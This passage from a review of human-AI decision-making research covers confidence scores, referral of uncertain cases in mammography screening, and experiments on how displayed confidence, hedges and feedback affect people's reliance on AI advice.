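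The Dutch system's probabilities also didn't match actual cancer rates. In the published examples, the system classified an entropy of 0.57 as certain and 0.86 as uncertain. Every referred examination therefore had an entropy above 0.57, which corresponds to a cancer probability of at least 13%. If the probabilities were calibrated, at least 13% of the referred examinations would have contained cancer, but fewer than 1% did. The thresholds still worked because the researchers had fitted them to real outcomes, but the probabilities would have badly misled a radiologist who saw them.

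In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) set a separate cut-off for each label. Their system gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. It clears examinations below the lower cut-off and marks those above the upper cut-off as suspicious. A radiologist decides the rest. In the main version, they set the lower cut-off to keep 97% of cancers above it and the upper one to keep 98% of normal examinations below it. Each cut-off limits the errors for one true label, much as class-conditional prediction sets do.

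The researchers chose the cut-offs on records from six German screening sites and then tested them on records from two other sites, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. They weighted the results to reflect how rare cancer is in screening. The table compares a single radiologist, the machine alone and five versions of the combined system. The first two columns give the targets for the lower and upper cut-offs.

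| Cancers kept above the lower cut-off | Normal examinations kept below the upper cut-off | Cancers found | Normal examinations judged normal | Examinations cleared by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Machine alone | – | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| 95% | 98% | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| 97% | 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 98% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
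| 97% | 99% | 88.4% | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| 97% | 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |

The machine alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures. In the main version (97% and 98%), the same machine improved both by deciding only the cases where its confidence was high.

The table also shows why separate cut-offs are useful. A clinic that wants to find more cancers can tighten the rule for "normal" from 97% to 99%. It then finds 1.2 percentage points more of the cancers, but the share of examinations the machine clears falls by 18.5 points. Or it can loosen the rule for "suspicious" from 98% to 95%, which finds 2.3 points more of the cancers and leaves the machine's clearances unchanged. However, about 22 more of every 1,000 normal examinations then go to the consensus conference, where radiologists discuss suspicious findings. The better choice depends on whether the clinic has less capacity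 for first readings or for conferences.

Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had detected, so the system's measured performance was the same whether it flagged or cleared a cancer that both radiologists had missed. The Dutch study partly avoids this weakness because its records also included cancers that came to light later. Double reading had found only about 72% of the cancers in those records. Vara, which developed the German system, funded Leibig's study and employed several of the researchers.

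### When people find the same cases hard

Referral helps only if the person is better than the machine at the referred cases. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations for which the machine's output was uncertain.

We can estimate how many more from the published figures. According to AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*, double reading found 72.3% of all cancers in the Dutch records and 88.9% of those in the examinations the machine classified with certainty. It must therefore have found only about 61% of the cancers in the other examinations. A similar calculation gives the predictive value of the radiologists' recalls.

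| | Machine certain | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Chance that the machine scores a cancer above a normal examination | 96% | 87% |
| Cancers found by double reading | 88.9% | about 61% |
| Predictive value of the radiologists' recalls | about 70% | about 17% |

The model mostly took over cases that radiologists were already reading well. When it was certain, it found 85.4% of cancers at the radiologists' false alarm rate, which was not significantly different from their 88.9%. Radiologists missed about four in ten cancers among the uncertain cases, but the model missed more, so referring those cases to radiologists was still the right choice.

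One reason may be dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see on an X-ray and was more common among the uncertain examinations. For women with dense breasts, a different test might help more than another reading of the same image.

Chow's reject rule with a fixed review cost also has a problem when the same cases are hard for both the classifier and the reviewers, because it then sends people mostly the cases where their review helps least.

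### Learning when people do better

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with CoDoC, a system that refers a case to a clinician if clinicians have done better than the machine on past cases with similar scores. For each past case, CoDoC needs the machine's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis.

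From these it estimates how often the machine and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. The designer chooses how much weight each group gets. CoDoC then refers cases in any range of scores where the clinicians' weighted accuracy is higher than the machine's. For example, if the machine is right 75% of the time at a score of 0.3 and clinicians are right 80% of the time, CoDoC refers those cases. If the machine is right 60% of the time at a score of 0.5 and clinicians 58%, CoDoC leaves those cases to the machine, even though its output is less certain at that score.

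Records often contain too few cancers to make such estimates reliable. A direct search for the best cut-offs may find many that fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates by drawing on cases with neighbouring scores. With plenty of records, the two approaches gave nearly identical results, but smoothing did better on a small American dataset.

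The largest test used records of 25,856 women from two British screening centres. CoDoC either decided a case itself or referred it to the usual double reading. One version found 68.3% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading alone, and reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

Another version found 71.0% of cancers, but specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) fell from 96.1% to 95.1%, or about 10 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers present this as a gain in sensitivity with no loss of specificity because their test counted any drop of less than five percentage points as no worse. That margin is very generous for screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

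Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Referring some cases to radiologists increased specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, but brought no significant improvement for the two most accurate ones.

To find out whether a better referral rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it to the same cases they tested it on. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on the two machines alone. There was almost no range of scores in which asking a radiologist helped. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before it hires reviewers.

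The check treats all cases with the same score alike. Radiologists may be better than the machine at some of these cases, such as those with an unusual disease, but a rule that uses only the score can't pick them out.

### How readers might behave differently

The radiologists in all these records worked without the machine, read easy and hard examinations mixed together, and had no warning that a case was doubtful. A working referral system would change all three conditions.

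Sending only some examinations to radiologists can change how often they see cancer. If the machine only clears women, nearly all the cancers remain among fewer examinations, so cancer becomes more common in the cases people read. In the Dutch replay, the machine also handled the most obvious cancers, and the referred examinations contained 8.6 cancers per 1,000, slightly fewer than the average of about 9. If radiologists also read the examinations the machine marked for recall, the figure would rise to about 14.

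The referred cases would still look more worrying than the usual mix. In the Dutch records, radiologists had recalled about 31 of every 1,000 women whose examinations the machine classified as uncertain, compared with 24 per 1,000 overall. Radiologists who see a higher share of suspicious images might start to recall women more readily, or they might get used to such images and recall fewer. They might also need more time per examination, in which case reading 38% fewer examinations would save less than 38% of their time. The study did not measure reading time.

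Readers would also know why they were seeing a case. This could help, since people in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment put in more effort when the AI's prediction was less confident. If so, the replay would underestimate the benefit of referral. But readers might also take the machine's uncertainty as a sign that something is wrong, and recall healthy women. Leibig and colleagues planned to hide the machine's classification of referred cases to avoid bias, but readers would still soon learn that the machine clears most normal examinations and that they receive only the ones it did not clear.

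Their replay also assumes that radiologists accept every high-confidence output, including the wrong ones. In practice, their system would fill in a normal report for the radiologist to sign, or warn a radiologist who had overlooked a suspicious examination. Leibig and colleagues argue, correctly, that people who fix the machine's errors can only improve the results, but people can also reject correct outputs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* counted 2,233 such warnings in real use, and radiologists accepted only 1,077 of them.

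*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented at the RSNA conference in late 2026. The system marks positive and negative predictions as reliable or uncertain, and advises radiologists to use their own judgement on the uncertain ones. Radiologists apparently used the system in the study, since Hall compares it with unassisted reading and Bahl calls for larger reader studies.

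Average sensitivity was 95% with the uncertainty guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without help. Specificity did not differ significantly. The gains in sensitivity are large, but the study was probably small. The percentages match 57, 44 and 37 out of 60, as they would if three readers had each judged 20 cancers.

The mix of cases was also very different from screening. Without help, readers were right about only 66.4% of the examinations they called normal, which suggests that about half of all the cases were cancers. With 10 cancers per 1,000 examinations, unaided readers who found the same share of cancers would be right about more than 99% of the examinations they called normal.

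## Experiments that show people a confidence score

Researchers can't tell from replays whether a confidence score changes what people do, so they also run experiments in which some people see the score and others don't, or some see a more accurate score than others. Most participants are members of the public working online, on tasks that anyone can learn in a few minutes.

### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

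In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education. They made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use a classifier's. Half also saw the classifier's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten it is right about similar people. The confidence scores were well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence ranges, so participants saw low-confidence cases more often than they normally would.

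When the score was above 80%, people who saw it took the classifier's answer much more often than people who did not, and when the score was below 60%, they seemed to take the answer slightly less often. People who saw no score trusted the classifier about equally whatever its confidence. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the classifier's answer. But showing the score did not raise final accuracy.

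Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between the cases that were hard for people and those that were hard for the classifier. When the classifier's confidence was high, people had usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changed little. When its confidence was low, people relied more on themselves, but their own answers were no better than the classifier's. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the classifier, which was more accurate at every level of confidence.

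Because the classifier is more accurate than people even on the doubtful cases, someone doing a yes-or-no task with nothing else to go on should follow it in every disagreement. Suppose that on the doubtful cases the classifier is right 55% of the time and people are right 50% of the time. The cases that both get right count equally towards both figures, so in every 100 doubtful cases, there must be five more that only the classifier gets right than that only the person gets right. A low confidence score is a reason to check only if checking can turn up new information, and these participants had the same eight facts as the classifier.

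Half of the participants had an advantage in theory, because the researchers told them that their classifier ignored marital status. This did not significantly change how much they trusted it, which was reasonable, because it was right on 83% of ordinary test cases, compared with 84% for the full version. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

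*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 people each labeled 192 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 labels. Each person worked with a classifier that was worse than an average person, about as good, or better. Some saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 labels shaded in green, with darker shades for labels in which the classifier was more confident.

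The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier. It lowered them by 23% with the worst and made no significant difference with the middle one. If people without the shading were right 75% of the time, these changes would take them to 77% with the best classifier and 70% with the worst. The shading also led people to change their answers more often with the worst classifier and less often with the best.

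The worst classifier had the largest calibration error, so its dark green shading may have misled people, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues note that they can't separate this effect from that of its low accuracy. The shading also showed the classifier's alternative answers, much as a prediction set does, so confidence may not explain all of the effects. The statistical analysis, as described, adjusted for how distorted each photograph was but not for differences between people. With only 20 to 24 people in each group, the effects are probably less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

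### A label that gives the answer away

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a much larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI system, and could then change their answer. The advice was scripted to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right. Each piece of advice came with high, medium or low confidence.

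On eight puzzles, the adviser was confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated". On seven the pattern was reversed, and on the remaining five the confidence was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the reversed ones.

The study measures automation bias among people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice. It divides the number who ended up wrong by the number who ended up right. It calls under-reliance conservatism bias and measures it with the same ratio among people who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice. The table shows each ratio as the percentage of people who ended up wrong.

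| | Confidence matched correctness | Confidence reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (right at first, wrong advice) | 0.14 (12%) | 0.46 (32%) |
| Under-reliance (wrong at first, correct advice) | 0.54 (35%) | 6.29 (86%) |

The 20-point difference is between a perfect confidence signal and its exact opposite. On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, the advice was labelled "high" confidence whenever it was right and "low" whenever it was wrong, and on the other seven the labels were reversed. Any real score lies somewhere in between, and even a calibrated classifier is wrong in one of every ten cases to which it gives 90% confidence, so the 20 points don't measure the benefit of calibration.

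The effect of the label can be roughly estimated. If high-confidence advice is right 80% of the time and low-confidence advice 20% of the time, four cases in five resemble the eight puzzles and one in five resembles the seven, for an average gain of about 16 points. If the label had nothing to do with correctness, the cases would split evenly and the gain would be 11 points. On these figures, a fairly informative label adds about 5 points to what people would gain from the advice anyway.

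This assumes that people would react to each label as they did in the study and that the two sets of puzzles were equally hard. Neither is certain, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order. The study also had no group that got advice without a confidence label, so it cannot show whether displaying confidence is better than leaving it out.

The table is, however, a good measure of how strongly people respond to the displayed confidence level. Wrong advice was labelled low confidence in the left column and high confidence in the right, and correct advice was labelled the other way round. The results therefore help assess the idea of displaying a lower confidence than the designer believes, so that users check the advice more carefully. Changing "high" to "low" cut automation bias from 32% to 12%, but it raised under-reliance from 35% to 86%. If both errors are equally bad, the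 change helps only if users correct the machine at least 2.7 times as often as the machine could correct them.

That balance shifts when one error is worse than the other. In the hospital example, accepting a wrong "clear" is 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Showing low confidence for "clear" would then be worthwhile even if the machine were right up to 7.5 times as often as the doctor when the two disagreed. But the hospital can get the same caution honestly by keeping the true score and requiring a review.

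Real confidence scores may also be least informative where users most need them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 23 experienced trivia players in 24 matches. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When people and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right hardly better than chance. On one question, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The correct answer was nitrogen, which the players had already given.

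A score that is accurate on average can still fail in this way, because much of its accuracy may come from easy questions on which everyone agrees. The human-AI teams still did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of cases, and a wrong one misled them in 1.7%. Gor and colleagues used AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer systems may have more informative scores.

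### Advisers that are too sure or not sure enough

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested miscalibration more realistically in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The simulated adviser was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 10 photographs, then labelled 30 more without being told the correct answers.

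In one experiment, 126 people got no information about the adviser's calibration. In a second, another 126 learned before practising whether their adviser was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether the answers were right after each practice photograph, and saw overall accuracy at the end. The gains in the table are in percentage points over people's first answers.

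| Adviser's average confidence | Advice adopted, not told | Accuracy gain, not told | Advice adopted, told | Accuracy gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 | 46.1% | 8.0 |

When the adviser's confidence was too high or too low by an average of only 10 points, people missed out on about 5 of the 12 points they could have gained. The overconfident adviser led them to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice. Only 26% of those with the overconfident adviser and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem.

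More people noticed the miscalibration when they were told about it, with about three quarters now identifying it. But they did not use the advice significantly better. People who knew that their adviser was overconfident accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. They also rated its predictions as less trustworthy, although it was exactly as accurate as the other advisers.

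Part of this may come from the wording of the message, which gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That is a gap of 20 points, but the adviser's actual gap was 10, so anyone who took the example literally would have corrected twice as much as necessary. A message that stated the actual gap might work better, but developers who know the gap can correct the score themselves.

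People did well with the honest score here, unlike in the income experiment. Participants without help recognised about 65% of the photographs, so a gain of 12 points would take them to about 77%, above the adviser's 70%. People and the adviser must often have erred on different photographs, so combining their judgements could beat either alone. However, nobody in these experiments saw advice without a score, so we don't know how much the score itself contributed.

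### The user's own confidence moves too

To choose between an AI's answer and their own, a user has to compare the AI's confidence with theirs. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the two are not independent. Its 270 participants each made 120 income predictions like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment: 40 alone, then 40 with an AI that was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%, then another 40 alone.

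While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80%. It was still closer than before in the last 40 predictions, which they made without the AI. Their accuracy without its help stayed at about 64%, so a shift towards 80% makes someone who started at 70% confidence more overconfident and someone who started at 90% less overconfident.

The shift was smaller when people learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and in that group the researchers could no longer detect it after the AI was removed. The shift did not depend on whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or decided alone while people watched. No group made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice may explain some of the shift.

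The human-alignment remedy calibrates the classifier separately for each level of the user's own confidence, which requires users to state their confidence before they see the AI's. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment did this for every prediction, but the scores they had seen on earlier cases still shifted their confidence. This complicates the remedy, because a doctor's "high suspicion" might mean something different after six months with the system than it did when the developers collected their data.

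Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used a card game to vary how well an AI's confidence aligned with people's own. Players saw part of a pile of red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They stated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. Three groups had the same AI but saw differently distributed cards, which changed how well its confidence aligned with theirs. Decisions were better when the alignment was closer.

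The cards could affect how well people play, so differences between these groups are hard to attribute to alignment alone. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe a more informative comparison, in which a fourth group saw the same distribution of cards as one of the others, but with AI scores that the researchers had adjusted to be closer to alignment. The game is far simpler than a real diagnosis, because the only information that matters is a count of cards.

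### Giving people only the uncertain cases

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment is much larger than any of these, and its 2026 version tests several ways of dividing the work. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that each statement was true, and they could look things up online.

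People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when it put the probability at 50%, judging 62% of those statements correctly. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it put the probability at 50%.

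The reduced effort did little damage to the quality of people's own information. Overconfidence did more damage, and 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Earlier research on radiologists found the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it.

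In the second stage, another 2,000 people worked under five different arrangements:

| Who decides | What people see about the AI's prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Only the average for the cases they get (57%) | 74.7% |
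| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Exact probability | 74.9% |

If people must make every decision, it clearly helps to show them the AI's confidence, and three confidence levels work as well as an exact number. But accuracy was higher when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. The 0.2-point difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, so the best thresholds for automatic decisions were nearly the same for the two labels, at 67% confidence for "false" and 69% for "true". The thresholds would be far apart in a hospital, where the two kinds of error are not equally serious. People in this task could also add information to an uncertain prediction by looking up the statement, which participants in the income experiment could not do.

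The benefit of sharing the work also shrinks as the AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search gets 86.4% of the statements right on its own. If people respond to its scores as they did to GPT-4o's, the best division of the work would leave them 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%, and would beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. Showing people every score and letting them decide would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

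### Exaggerating on purpose

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, a designer might display more confidence than the AI has. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that this can sometimes improve users' accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues, summarising the result, say this is because people interpret probabilities poorly.

The objection to exaggerating confidence scores is that people may find out. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen in their fact-checking task if a designer chose the most effective exaggeration. The display would show 100% whenever the real probability of "true" was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. If people kept responding to the numbers as before, they would be right 74.7% of the time, nearly as good as letting the AI decide the confident cases. Once they learned what "100%" meant, accuracy would drop to 73.3%, slightly below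 the 73.5% for unaltered scores. The exaggeration would no longer persuade them, and they could not tell a 75% case from a 99% case.

This is a calculation that nobody has tested in an experiment. How soon the benefit would disappear depends on how fast people learn that the confidence is exaggerated. The experiment with city photographs suggests that they may learn slowly, since only about a quarter of participants could tell that their adviser was overconfident after ten photographs without feedback. The benefit might therefore last longest in workplaces where users seldom discover the right answer, but in those workplaces nobody would notice if the exaggeration did harm.

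Exaggerated confidence did harm in the city experiments, where the overconfident adviser reduced people's gains from 12 points to 7. The conflict with the 2022 result may be due to who was making the mistakes. Exaggeration helps if people keep overruling a machine that is right, as they did in the fact-checking task. With the city photographs, people using unexaggerated scores probably already did better than the adviser alone, so pushing them to trust it more made them give up correct answers.

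The same reasoning applies to exaggerating confidence for only one label. Even if overstating confidence in "disease" and understating it in "clear" improved decisions at first, the designer would have to know which way users err on each label and keep checking that this had not changed.

### Across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two performed better alone.

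The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team found both patterns with the same experimental design. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

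In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, whether an experiment displayed the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Their suggestion that researchers put less emphasis on this question goes further than the evidence allows, because the experiments that displayed confidence also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The analysis also averages over good and bad scores. If displaying confidence helps with an accurate classifier and hurts with a poor one, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found, the average could be close to zero even if both effects are real. The result is still evidence against assuming that displaying a confidence score always improves decisions.

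In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues offer a different explanation for the disappointing averages. They re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that participants seldom had a chance to learn. The typical study had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. In the 10 papers that included feedback, humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). In the rest, they tended to do worse (by 0.17).

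Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues did not test whether feedback makes confidence scores more useful.

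The individual experiments give mixed evidence that feedback helps. The trivia teams, who heard the right answers during play, cut their errors on team questions from 28% to 18% over the rounds. But Zhang and colleagues gave feedback after every prediction, and the confidence score still did not improve accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, people also saw the correct answer after each statement, and they got faster with practice but hardly more accurate. Feedback can teach users how far to trust a score, but it can't give them the knowledge they would need to correct the machine on doubtful cases.

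## Experiments that compare ways of flagging uncertainty

A system can flag uncertainty by giving a confidence score, expressing doubt in words, highlighting the doubtful part of an answer, reporting how it did on similar cases, or opening with a general warning. To compare these flags, researchers have to measure acceptance of correct and incorrect outputs separately, because a flag that lowers both equally makes people trust the system less without helping them tell which outputs are wrong.

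### Advice without a flag

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice, and the researchers had picked questions on which that advice was nearly always wrong. They did not flag any of the advice as uncertain. The table shows how often people said "I don't know", with and without money at stake (10 cents gained for a right answer and lost for a wrong one).

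| Experiment | Participants | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 2, without money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while people's average confidence rose from 30 to 76. With money at stake, people asked for advice a little less often and the share of correct answers with AI rose to 17%, still far below the 33% for people who were paid but had no AI. In experiment 4, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the results were similar.

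These figures show that people who would otherwise have admitted they didn't know gave the model's answer instead, and felt surer of it. A flag would have to counter that effect, but the figures don't show whether one would have helped. They also don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, since the questions were chosen to make the model fail. Three stronger models often got most of them right.

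### Hedges in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of verbal hedges, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Everyone could look things up online. One group had no AI, and the other three saw AI answers from a fictional search engine, four right and four wrong. The first of these three groups saw plain answers. In the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but".

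The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same questions) | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
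| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Both hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Over all eight questions, accuracy was 63.9% with plain answers, 72.8% in the first-person group and 67.9% in the impersonal group, though the difference between the impersonal group and plain answers could be due to chance. Analyzing right and wrong answers separately was exploratory, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

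Random hedges may have helped by prompting people to check the AI's answers, even though they couldn't point people to the errors. Checking exposes a wrong answer and confirms a right one. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The AI was also wrong half the time, so almost anything that led people to look elsewhere was likely to help. People who never saw the AI did best, at 74.2%.

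First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 for plain answers), while impersonal hedges had no such effect. For a system that is usually right, this reluctance might matter more than the extra checking.

Badly placed hedges help much less when people can't check the AI's work. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. The person can see the target pattern but not the AI's pieces. In the main experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

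Another group saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a hedge on moves that the researchers knew to be wrong. They accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The improvement is large, but part of it may come from the descriptions, and no working system has the researchers' information about which moves are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues therefore also tried placing the hedges where the AI's own estimate was most uncertain. When a wrong move was compared with a right one, the estimated uncertainty was higher for the wrong move only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. These hedges did not improve people's decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

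The AI's estimated uncertainty rose when instructions were vague, as it should have. But when several pieces looked alike, the AI's error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the estimate hardly changed. A flag based on that estimate would miss many of the errors caused by similar-looking pieces.

### Highlighting the doubtful part

A hedge casts doubt on a whole answer, even if only one word is wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues colour-coded parts of AI search answers, and Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted parts of AI-suggested computer code. Kim and colleagues count both experiments as support for showing uncertainty, particularly if the estimates are well calibrated.

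In the code experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found it more useful to highlight the parts that programmers were likely to edit than the parts the model had been unlikely to generate. A language model may give a word a low probability only because there were several good ways to continue. A programmer could call a variable "total" or "sum", for instance, and neither would be an error. Designers of classifiers face a similar choice, because a low score for the top label can mean either that the output is probably wrong or that two labels fit almost equally well.

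### Percentages, frequencies and similar cases

People often misread percentages, so Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested other ways of presenting the same number. Fifty people without medical training judged whether 15 skin images showed cancer. They decided first, then saw the answer of an AI that was right on 12 of the images, and then decided again. Depending on the group, the AI's answer came with

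- no confidence score,
- the raw score as a percentage,
- a calibrated percentage, or
- a calibrated frequency. A confidence of 72% became a statement that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

People switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher, but only with the frequency format. This didn't protect them from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and people had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 44% of the time with no score, 50% with the raw score, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. These differences could all be due to chance.

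Across the four groups, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong (46 of 86 cases, 53%) as when it was right (154 of 289, 53%). Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% only because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

The set included only three wrong AI answers, so one image could distort the results. One of the three was a cancer that the AI had called benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer on their own. A format that helps people understand the AI's confidence does not help them with errors the AI makes with such high confidence.

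The format may also affect how well people judge themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), the calibration error of people's confidence in themselves fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw an AI's original scores, but barely changed in groups that saw recalibrated scores or categories. People's confidence tends to move towards the AI's, so one speculative explanation is that scores that are too low offset people's overconfidence. The result concerns people's confidence in themselves, not whether they accept the right outputs.

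Another option is to show users how accurate the AI has been on similar cases instead of its confidence. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. To estimate the AI's reliability for each case, the researchers trained a decision tree on its past mistakes. The tree grouped people in the data, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for similar individuals.

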